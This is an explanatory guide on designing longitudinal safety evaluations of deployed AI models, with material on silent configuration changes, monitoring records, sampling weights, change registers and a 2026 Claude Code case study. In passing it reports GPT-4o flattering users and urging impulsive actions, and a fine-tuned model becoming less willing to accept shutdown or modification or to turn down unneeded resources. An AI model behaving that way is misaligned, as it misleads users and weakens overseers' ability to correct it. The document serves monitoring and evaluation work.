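# Tracking the Behaviour of Deployed AI Models over Time: How to Design Longitudinal Safety Evaluations

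## Why one test before release is not enough

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most of what it can do comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. Nearly everyone uses the weights through a product such as ChatGPT, or through software that sends requests to an endpoint, the address and model name used to reach a model running on a company's computers. The company adds instructions, filters, tools and other software around the weights, and any of these can change the reply.

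Before release, developers test AI systems for harmful behaviour, such as helping with dangerous requests, deceiving or flattering people, or giving way to users who try to trick them. A snapshot evaluation tests one version of a system for such behaviour at one time. A longitudinal evaluation repeats the same measurement while people are using the system, so that an evaluator can compare results from different dates. A deployed system can change while keeping its name, as GPT-4o did. OpenAI launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it within a year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

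### What a snapshot establishes

Suppose an evaluator sends 500 harmful requests to a system, and a grader (a person or another AI model) labels each reply as a refusal or a failure. The system refuses 490 times, so its refusal rate is 98%. That figure describes one grader's judgments of the replies to those 500 requests on that day. It also describes one configuration, meaning everything that determines the system's answers. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object", a description that roughly fits any snapshot of a hosted model.

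Settings that look minor are part of the configuration too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers to safety questions still looked normal when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and became visibly worse only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A test in the default setting could therefore pass a model that fails once an operator turns reasoning off to save money. More broadly, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a system can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and downstream systems.

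A test before release can also miss a problem that repeating the test would not catch. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and a small group of trial users had liked it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so running the same tests every week afterwards would have missed it too. Tests before release help most when they cover the situations a model will actually face, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), but developers only partly know what those situations will be.

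### What can change under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface, where a chatbot and an endpoint with the same label may differ. Anyone who has to keep records needs finer categories.

| Part of the configuration | What it does | How it can change while the name stays the same |
|---|---|---|
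| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | The developer trains the model further, or points the name at a newer model |
| Reasoning and sampling settings | Control how long the model reasons and how random its wording is | The operator changes a default |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's message | The operator adds or removes a line |
| Tools, retrieval and memory | Let the model search, run code or use stored text | A new tool appears, or the documents behind a search change |
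| Filters | Screen requests and replies for harmful content | The operator retrains a filter or moves its threshold |
| Routing | Picks the model or server that handles a request | The operator changes the rule, or load shifts between servers |
| Serving software and hardware | Carry out the arithmetic | Engineers lower the numerical precision, or move to another chip or compiler |

A model's name is a weak guide to which model is running. Abraham and Bucknall show that the identifier deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini calls this "product drift", because the name came to refer to a different model, and reserves "version drift" for cases where the model stays the same but the provider changes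 how it serves it. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own endpoint lacks, so the same model can behave differently on the two services. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a hosted model can change without a new version number, whereas programmers adopt a new version of a software library on purpose.

Several parts of a deployed system can change within days. To undo the sycophantic update, OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, then began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. An evaluator who tested on Saturday, early on Monday and on Wednesday would have measured three different configurations of GPT-4o.

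All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, and seven publish safety figures, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system running today is the one in the published evaluation. A dated name helps, but outsiders have to take the provider's word for it, and it doesn't cover the filters or the system prompt.

### How behaviour can drift when the weights are frozen

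A deployed model's measured behaviour can change even if the company leaves its weights alone. Every row of the table after the first names a part of the system that can change while the weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of degraded answers to faults in routing, server configuration and a compiler. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces another episode to a reasoning default, a caching bug and a line in a system prompt. Measured behaviour can also change for reasons outside the system, when people ask different things or evaluators score the replies differently.

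A little arithmetic keeps these apart. Sort the traffic, the real requests that a system handles, into kinds. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be each kind's share of the traffic, and p₁, p₂ and so on the rate at which the system misbehaves on that kind. The true overall rate is

r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

No one observes r directly. A grader catches a fraction s of the bad replies and wrongly flags a fraction f of the good ones, so the measured rate is

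m = s·r + f·(1 − r)

A change in the system alters the p terms, a change in its use alters the w terms, and a change in the measurement alters s or f. All three changes move m, the value shown on the chart.

In a hypothetical example, a system misbehaves on 0.2% of ordinary requests and on 4% of requests for personal advice, which make up 5% of traffic. The overall rate is 0.39%. If the share of personal advice doubles to 10%, the rate rises by about half, to 0.58%, although no engineer has changed the system. ChatGPT's use shifted in a similar way. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen a year before. Language also changes. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) lists new words such as Ebola and Zika, and changing documentation habits in hospitals, among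 the reasons for retesting a language system. It treats the replacement of a hosted model as a separate problem, which can arise even if the input stays the same. New vocabulary can also raise a p term in the formula, because the system now faces harder requests of the same kind, but the cause is still a change in use.

The measured rate can also change when the system and traffic stay the same. If r stays at 0.39% and the grader catches 90% of bad replies but wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the measured rate is 1.35%. With a stricter grader that wrongly flags 2% of good replies, it rises to 2.34%. When misbehaviour is rare, most flags are false, and a small change in the grader can affect the measured rate more than a large change in the system. The grader is often a hosted model too, so it is subject to every silent change in the table.

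Kaplan argues that a grader's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. By the formula, this is almost correct. When s and f are constant, the false flags cancel, and the measured difference is (s − f) times the true difference, which here makes it slightly too small, at 0.89 of its true size. The argument fails if the grader cannot recognise the new kind of behaviour.

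A fixed set of test questions (probes) keeps the w terms constant, so it is good for detecting changes in the system but cannot detect changes in how the system is used. Which changes in the reading count as drift depends on the question being studied. In a study of a new filter, for example, the filter is the intervention, and drift is any change in the reading that the filter did not cause.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

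The best-known attempt to measure such change also shows how it can be misread. In 2023 OpenAI offered March and June versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through its API. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to all four, covering four tasks at first and eight in a revision of the paper. Because the versions were labelled, they already knew that the system had changed and wanted to find out how much its behaviour had changed.

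| What the researchers measured in GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a number is prime, 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| The same task with composite numbers added | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered, 50 problems | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered, out of 100 | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |
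| Opinion-poll questions answered, out of 1,506 | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Many readers took the first row as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that every number in the test was prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tested both versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30 so that no shortcut would reveal the answer. The March version called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. Neither was really checking for divisors. In one March transcript, the model wrongly found a remainder when dividing 4,323 by 3, which gives exactly 1,441, and concluded that 4,323 was prime.

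The revised test, which includes composites, still shows a fall from 84.0% to 51.1%, but it is also flawed, because many of its composites can be recognised from the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew them at random, and about two thirds of composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. If half the numbers in the test were primes and the March version did as well on those as before, it got roughly 70% of the composites right, which is close to what it would get by checking only the last digit. The June version's 51.1% is what a system scores by answering "not prime" almost every time. So the March version was probably doing a little more than always saying "prime", but much less than working out the answers by arithmetic.

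The apparent fall in code quality came from the scoring. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the online judge could not run it and marked the answer as failed. When the researchers removed the extra text, GPT-4's score rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability (what a model can do) from behaviour (what it does with a given prompt). They found no evidence of lost capability, but they accepted that behaviour had changed and that this breaks products whose prompts and software rely on the old behaviour. For a safety evaluation, the change in behaviour matters more than the lack of evidence for lost capability, because a system that starts complying with harmful requests is a safety problem even if it is still able to refuse them.

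Random variation between runs also doesn't explain all of the shift. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion questions between March and June, while two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June.

The safety result needs more careful reading than it usually gets. The model should have declined all 100 sensitive questions, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The prime-number test had the same flaw, since one answer was correct throughout. GPT-4 also stopped answering most opinion questions over the same months, so part of its apparent gain in safety may have been a general reluctance to answer. Including harmless questions that resembled the harmful ones could have shown whether it was refusing more selectively or just refusing more. GPT-3.5 went from answering 2 of the 100 questions to answering 8, but so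 small a change is weak evidence that it became less safe.

Results can also change for a model version with a fixed date in its name. Facchini had one such version of GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university, in September 2025 and again a year later. The prompts were identical to the byte, and the outcome was a sum of money, so no AI grader was needed. The pattern of bias across the nine measured effects differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). The advantage for graduates of elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 in a repeat five weeks later. No single effect passed the strictest test on its own, and one repeat is a limited baseline, so the study is better evidence that something changed than of what changed. Kaplan cites a more pronounced case, in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful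 behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months under one model name.

### The order of work

The evaluator first records the system's configuration, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. Facchini's 2025 run did not store the model name returned with each reply, so the collection code is now the only evidence of which model was used that year. The evaluator then runs the probes twice on an unchanged system to measure how much two readings differ by chance. A later reading can count as detecting a change only after this calibration. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, lists detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring deployed AI.

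After finding a shift on the probes, the evaluator estimates how often the misbehaviour occurs in real traffic, because the probes do not measure how many users are affected. The evaluator then traces the shift to the system, its use or the measurement, and where possible to one dated change. The last step is to decide whether to roll back, restrict, investigate further or do nothing, but the evaluator should write down the threshold for that decision before taking the first measurement.

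## What a monitoring pipeline should record

A monitoring pipeline is the software that collects a system's answers, passes them to a grader and stores the results. Before the first measurement, the evaluator has to decide what to collect and what to record about each answer.

### Four streams of evidence

Fixed probes show whether the system's answers to the same questions have changed. They are often single messages, each sent in a new conversation. All 248,400 calls in Facchini's investment study were of this kind, with no system prompt and no memory of earlier calls. Results from such probes are easy to compare, but the probes cannot reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations or only inside one product.

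Sampled traffic shows how often the system misbehaves with real users. The operator draws conversations at random and has a grader score them. Real traffic also contains requests that no tester thought of, and *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends adding the prompts and failures found in production logs to the next round of tests. But a change in the rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret, because the users may have changed as well as the system.

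In replay, the evaluator gives the current system the opening of a real past conversation and has it generate a new reply. The evaluator can give the same openings to an old and a new configuration to see whether the two behave differently on real requests. But the openings go out of date, and a user who had received a different reply might have written something else next.

Incident and user reports can reveal failures that nobody had thought to measure. They cannot show how often failures occur, because most people who meet a problem probably never report it and the number of reports rises with publicity. Automated monitoring is still a poor substitute for them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share may well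 be higher for subtly harmful answers, which are less conspicuous than an outage. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form on which the reporter gives the dates when the problem began, when someone noticed it and when the system returned to normal, and marks each as known, estimated or unknown. The reporter also describes what the system did, without guessing at the cause.

All four streams should use the same record format. An evaluator who receives a complaint about an answer can then look up the configuration that produced it and search the probes and sampled traffic for similar answers.

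### The record, field by field

The table shows an example record for an invented coding assistant. The operator drew the conversation at random from real traffic, and a grader scored the assistant's seventh reply. Several of the values are hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes its hash, so two equal hashes show that two prompts are identical, even if the operator doesn't store the text with every record.

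| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Record and stream | r-0048213, sampled traffic |
| Time | Sent 17 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC; finished 14:03:51 |
| Model | Requested: coder-large; returned: coder-large-2026-10-02 |
| Rest of the configuration | System prompt 9c41…; tool definitions 77e0…; filter version 12 |
| Reasoning setting | User's choice: none; setting applied: medium; 412 reasoning tokens |
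| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; top-p 1.0; no seed; limit of 4,096 tokens |
| Interface | Command-line app, public build 3.8.1 |
| Routing and server pool | Europe, pool B, chip type 2 |
| Tools and memory state | Two file searches; one task passed to coder-small; 1 of 6 earlier blocks of reasoning included |
| Conversation position | Conversation c-771, turn 7; 40 seconds since the last message; longest earlier gap 74 minutes |
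| Sampling probability | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 |
| Grader | grader-2026-08; prompt 51ab…; threshold 0.5 |
| Raw score | 0.31, where higher is worse; label: acceptable |
| Outcome of the request | Complete and well formed, after one retry |

OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software logs its activity, has published a list of fields for generative AI, so programmers do not have to invent all of these fields themselves. The list, *Gen AI*, has since moved to a separate repository. It covers the model, the sampling settings, tool calls, token counts and evaluation scores, but it has no field for the reasoning setting or the grader's version, so an evaluator who follows it has to add them.

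A pipeline should record the **exact time** of each reading, which lets an evaluator match the reading to a known change and helps separate the effect of a question from the effect of when it was asked. Facchini sent six business pitches to each model in the same order, so any difference between pitches could also have come from a change in the model during the run. Sending them in random order would have prevented this. In five of the runs, the repetition numbers showed the order of the repetitions but not how much time had passed.

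**Model and configuration.** The pipeline should record both the model name the software requested and the name returned in the response, because a provider can redirect the request. In OpenTelemetry's example, the request is for gpt-4 and the response comes from gpt-4-0613. Facchini logged both names in 2026 and they matched on every call, but a match does not prove that the model stayed the same. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 gave different results five weeks apart under the same returned name, although with only one repeat Facchini could not tell a real change from noise.

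The 2025 calls lacked the returned name, so Facchini used billing records instead. The token totals for three of the four models agreed with the study's own records to within a few per cent, but the fourth could not be checked because OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. The collection code had saved every prompt in full, and without that copy Facchini could not have shown a year later that the prompts had not changed. Probes contain no personal data, so there is little reason not to keep their full text. The operator can keep one copy of each version of the system prompt, filters and tools, and put its hash in the records.

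**Reasoning setting.** The pipeline should record the value the system applied rather than "default", because the operator can change the default and the setting can alter safety readings considerably. The available settings also differ between providers. Facchini switched reasoning off for the newer OpenAI and DeepSeek models, set Claude to low effort, and left Google's on because users cannot turn it off. The number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model writes while working out its answer) is a useful check. If the average count halves while the setting stays the same, something else has probably changed.

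The pipeline should record sampling settings, including temperature, top-p and any seed. Temperature and top-p control how much chance enters into the choice of words. Some models don't accept them. In Facchini's study, Claude did not accept a temperature, while most of the others ran at 0.7, so the record should distinguish "not accepted" from "not set". A seed fixes the random choices, which makes a repeat more likely to give the same answer but does not guarantee it.

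**Interface.** A model can receive different instructions in an app than through an API, so the record should name the product and its exact build. The faults in Anthropic's April 2026 episode affected its coding products but not the API, so a programme that probed only the API would have missed them.

A monitoring pipeline should record which server pool handled each request. In August 2025, Anthropic sent some requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Anthropic reports that this affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. At the initial rate, about four of 500 probes would have been misrouted. If the failure rate were 2% on the right servers and 20% on the wrong ones, the overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.14%.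 With the pool recorded, an evaluator can compare the failure rates of the two groups directly.

Two other faults overlapped with this one. According to InfoQ (2025), misconfigured servers corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on 25–28 August and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and a compiler fault interfered with the choice of the next token. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so the pipeline should also record the chip type. Outside evaluators cannot see any of these details, so they should enter "unknown" rather than leave the field blank, and keep the response's identifier, which the provider may be able to trace.

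**Tools and memory state.** The record should list the tools the system called, the stored text included in the request and any other model that did part of the work. Users quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) complained that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this was visible only in detailed logs. If a record names only the main model, the evaluator will attribute the smaller model's mistakes to it.

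**Conversation position.** The pipeline should record each message's turn number and conversation identifier, because a model can behave differently late in a conversation than at the start. Evaluators can then compare behaviour at the same point in different conversations. The pipeline should also record the time since the previous message, because software may delete or summarise stored material after a pause.

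**Grader and raw score.** The grader needs its own version record. Facchini recommends keeping the prompt text and its hash, the outcome scale, and even the currency and rounding rules. For an AI grader, that means recording the model, its prompt and the threshold above which a score counts as a failure. The pipeline should also store the raw score, so that an evaluator who moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 can relabel all the earlier results and keep the series comparable. Storing the evaluated model's answers is even better because a new grader can then rescore them, though privacy rules limit how long an operator may keep real conversations.

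Reducing several outcomes to one score can hide a change. In Facchini's study, DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities €30,435 more than other funded founders, while its successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the bias had mostly moved to the earlier decision of whether to fund a founder at all, where the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A pipeline that recorded only the average sum for funded founders would have shown an improvement.

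*A Distributional Framework* suggests keeping the distribution of answers from each period and measuring its distance both from the previous period and from the original baseline. An evaluator needs the comparison with the baseline to detect slow change. If a failure rate rises by half a percentage point a month, no single monthly change looks alarming, but after ten months the rate has risen by five points.

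A request can time out, reach the length limit, trigger a filter or return output that the software cannot read. The pipeline should record each of these with its own code, because the failures may not be random. Suppose 1,000 probes produce 20 bad answers, 950 good ones and 30 that never arrive. Dropping the missing answers gives a rate of bad answers of 2.1%, but the true rate could be from 2% to 5%.

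A monitoring pipeline should keep malformed answers. Facchini's data included 251 of them. In one model's run they clustered at certain hours and among founders with minority names or from less prestigious universities, so leaving them out would have biased the result. A fixed rule recovered all of them. They made little difference, changing that model's measured effect by at most 0.007 standard deviations, but Facchini could establish this only because the answers had been kept. The pipeline should also log retries, because a retried request can enter the data twice, as one did in that study.

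### Why every record needs its sampling probability

Operators rarely store all their traffic, and they have good reason to keep more of the suspicious part. In a hypothetical month, a system handles 1,000,000 conversations and a filter flags 20,000 of them. The operator stores every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the other 980,000, which makes 29,800 records. The grader finds misbehaviour in 3,000 of the flagged conversations and in 10 of the randomly sampled ones. Dividing 3,010 by 29,800 gives a rate of 10.1%, which is far too high for the traffic as a whole because flagged conversations make up two thirds of the records but only 2% of the traffic.

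To correct for this, the evaluator counts each record as 1/π conversations, where π is the probability that the operator would store it. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* calls this number the adjusted count. A flagged conversation has π = 1 and counts once. An unflagged one has π = 0.01 and counts a hundred times. The estimated rate is

(sum of 1/π over the bad records) ÷ (sum of 1/π over all records)

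which here gives (3,000 + 10 × 100) ÷ (20,000 + 9,800 × 100), or 0.4%.

Now suppose that the following month the operator stores 5% of unflagged conversations and nothing else changes. There are now 69,000 records, of which 3,050 are bad. The corrected rate is still 0.4%, but the uncorrected rate falls from 10.1% to 4.4%, which would look like a large safety improvement on a chart.

Each record has to include its sampling probability, because the probability can differ by product, country or filter result and can change during the day. Reconstructing it later from old settings files is slow and often impossible. In OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, software stores a number with each record, passes that number from one service to the next, and the probability can be calculated from it. When an operator samples twice, the two probabilities have to be multiplied. In the example record, the operator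 stored 1% of conversations and sent a fifth of those to the grader, so the combined probability is 0.2% and the record represents 500 conversations.

Weighting cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of selection, for instance because the user had opted out of logging. The estimate then covers only the remaining users. Large weights also make an estimate noisy. The ten bad conversations in the unflagged sample represent about 1,000, but a count of ten is compatible with a true total anywhere from roughly 500 to 1,800.

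### The change register

The records show which configuration produced each answer. The change register is a dated list of every change to the system, its surroundings and the measuring tools, and it shows when and why the configuration changed. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that it include model updates, further training, changes to safety filters and tool access, and approvals to deploy, and that operators also record changes in procedures and oversight.

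Each entry in the change register needs the old and new hashes of whatever changed, the reason for the change, the name of the person who approved it, and the dates on which it reached each share of users. If a new system prompt goes to 5% of users on Monday and to everyone on Thursday, an evaluator who records only Thursday as the start date will count three days of mixed traffic as traffic from before the change. The register should also include outside events that could change how people use the system, such as a launch in a new country or the start of the school year.

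Changes to the measuring tools are easy to forget, because the people who make them don't think they are changing the system. But a new grader, an edited grading prompt, a replaced probe, a different sampling rate or a fix to the code that parses the answers can each change the results. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating alert thresholds at regular intervals and after major system changes, and logging each decision. Recalibrating after a major system change can complicate longitudinal work, because when the threshold and the model change together, their effects are hard to separate. An operator who has kept the raw scores can apply both thresholds to the same answers and see how much of the shift comes from the threshold.

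Outside evaluators have to compile their register from what the provider publishes. Facchini analysed 43 passages from the documents of six firms. The firms gave dates when they replaced or retired models, but mostly not when they changed how they ran the same model. OpenAI, for example, warns in its documentation that it alters its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change a model's output, but it does not date these changes. Anthropic did date one such change, when it returned its model Fable 5 to service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights.

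Providers can edit these pages at any time, so the evaluator should save a copy with the date of access. The register should give the date each change took effect and the date the evaluator learned of it. It should also list planned retirements, because they limit how long the old and new models can run side by side. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice period with the actual one, the provider had promised six months and gave three.

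### Linking a release to its test and approval

A change register can show that a new system prompt went live on a certain day, but it may not show whether anyone had tested that prompt, or whether the person who approved it had seen the results. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a common log for both kinds of information. Training software, deployment tools and monitoring systems write to it automatically, and managers add their decisions by hand.

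Every entry in the log has a time, a type, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment. An evaluation entry holds the results for a particular version. An approval entry records the approver, the reasons, any conditions, and references to the test reports. A deployment entry records the date the version went live and its settings. Searching for a deployment's identifier brings up all of these in order. If someone skips a required check, a waiver entry records who allowed it and for how long. An industry could also require an approval entry before every deployment entry.

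The most useful check for longitudinal evaluation is whether the tested configuration is the one that went live. If the evaluation and deployment entries have different system-prompt hashes, the test does not cover the release.

Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint reaches the bank's reviewers months later, they need to know which model version, prompt template and settings were live in that channel, and who had approved the rollout. At many organisations this information is scattered across code logs, settings files and emails. With the log, the reviewers could get these facts quickly. They would still have to interview people and study the conversation to find out why the advice was bad, because the log gives a sequence of events, which, as Ojewale and colleagues make clear, does not establish a cause.

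To make tampering visible, each entry contains a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry breaks every link after it. However, someone who deletes the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check, and someone who controls the whole file can recalculate all the hashes. An organisation can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services for a similar purpose. The chain also cannot reveal events that were never recorded. Their evidence so far is a small open-source program that shows the log is easy to build. They leave it to future studies to test whether organisations would keep the log honestly and use it well.

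### A test case: Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding assistant. In the spring of 2026 users complained for weeks that it had got worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The complaints were about the quality of its work rather than its safety, but changes of the same kind could just as easily affect safety. A change register would have given this timeline:

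| Dates in 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Fault that cleared reasoning | Length limits in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | High | No | No |
| 16–19 April | High or above | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High or above | No | No |

The changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

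On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the app seemed frozen. The reasoning-setting field would have shown the change immediately if it recorded the value applied rather than the word "default". An evaluator would have seen the share of requests at medium effort jump on one day, while results at each effort level stayed about the same.

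Anthropic's tests of this change had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company accepted the trade-off and announced it inside the app, so InfoQ is not quite right that Anthropic's tests and internal use caught none of the three problems. The tests could not show how much users would mind. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and the company restored high effort on 7 April. A better record would not have prevented this, but it would have helped Anthropic connect the complaints to a decision it already knew about.

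Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model has access to its reasons for earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the app deleted it again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices.

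The fields for memory state and conversation position would have exposed this fault. The example record illustrates it with a 74-minute gap earlier in the conversation and, several turns later, only one of six reasoning blocks left. Token counts would have given a second clue, because the deletions also forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have read from a cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

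Without the gap field, the increase in failures would have been hard to detect. If 5% of sessions resume after a long pause and the failure rate in those sessions rises from 4% to 12%, the overall rate rises only from 4% to 4.4%.

The fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own staff. It arose only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the app displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the other code needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

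Ordinary probes would also have missed the fault, because each starts a new conversation. Replaying conversations rebuilt from stored text straight to the model would have missed it too, because the fault was in how the app handled the session. To catch it, a probe would have had to start a task in the public app, wait more than an hour and then continue for several turns. Version 2.1.101 of the app fixed the fault on 10 April, but people who had not updated presumably still had it after that date. The build number is therefore a better indicator than the date of who was affected.

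On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. A hash of the system prompt would have changed that day. The instruction was released together with a new model, Opus 4.7, so users who switched to it had a new prompt and a new model at once. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 got only the new prompt, and comparing their results before and after 16 April would have come closer to isolating its effect. Even this comparison may not have isolated the effect of the length limits, because Anthropic says they caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

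Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem because the set of evaluations was too narrow. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company does not say how many evaluations it ran or how much their results vary by chance. With enough evaluations, one will fall by 3% by chance, though chance is less likely to produce the same fall in two models. Removing the line on 20 April was easy and sensible, but the 3% drop is weak evidence of how much harm the line did.

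Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because users sent reports through the app's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had shifted from reading code before changing it towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her files were not a random sample of Claude Code's traffic, and InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report does not confirm everything she claimed, but the symptoms she described fit the problems Anthropic found. Tool calls can be counted without a grader, so a changed grader could not have caused the shift towards editing straight away.

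Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public build, run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes, and introduce risky changes gradually. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, but users still have no record of those changes. After 20 April, one user reported that the length instructions were still in the system prompt. A dated hash of the prompt for each build would have let anyone check this.

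## Calibrating a fixed set of test questions

Once the record format is settled, an evaluator can ask a system the same test questions in March and again in June. The results will differ somewhat even if the system hasn't changed, so the evaluator first has to find out how large a change must be for the questions to detect it. Kaplan's study of harmful medical advice applies the whole procedure to two small open models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not.

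### Writing the questions

A battery is a set of probes that measures one disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way. Kaplan wrote two batteries of 30 questions each. The self-interest battery tests whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need, and the oversight battery tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third battery consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

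The batteries are separate because an average over many dispositions can hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dispositions at once with 47 questions. After fine-tuning (extra training) on harmful medical advice, Qwen's overall share of acceptable answers fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval of −8.2 to +2.4. But the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight. Averaged over seven dispositions, two falls of that size lower the overall share by about 5 points, too little for that run to detect.

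Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two dispositions, and self-interest fell by 12 points on them instead of 18. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a disposition because its first result was extreme, so the final estimate should come from new questions.

A total score can also hide changes within one battery. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. The numbers of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right are worth reporting alongside the net change.

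Kaplan checked every question against four criteria. Reasonable reviewers should agree on which answer is acceptable. If the right answer depends on who is in charge, the setting must establish who that is, for example through the system prompt, because any user can claim authority. A self-interest question must offer the model more than its task needs. A chat question should ask what the model would do, because it can't take actions such as sending an email. Evaluators also need to set the scoring rules in advance. Kaplan counted hedged answers as unacceptable, but another evaluator might score them differently.

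A pilot run shows which questions the model misreads. In Kaplan's study, some answers took no position, for example because the model treated the question as being about the user's own affairs. Excluding these removed 24–30% of Llama's paired answers. The main results held, but many answers were wasted.

The pilot also shows the model's baseline. If the model already gives the acceptable answer 97% of the time, its score can rise by only three percentage points, so the battery can barely measure improvement. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate each question's difficulty, which helps in choosing questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

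Paraphrases protect against results that depend on one wording. Kaplan had another AI model write six versions of each self-interest and oversight question, which gave 180 probes per battery. Kaplan reviewed every version before use.

### Comparing answers from two dates

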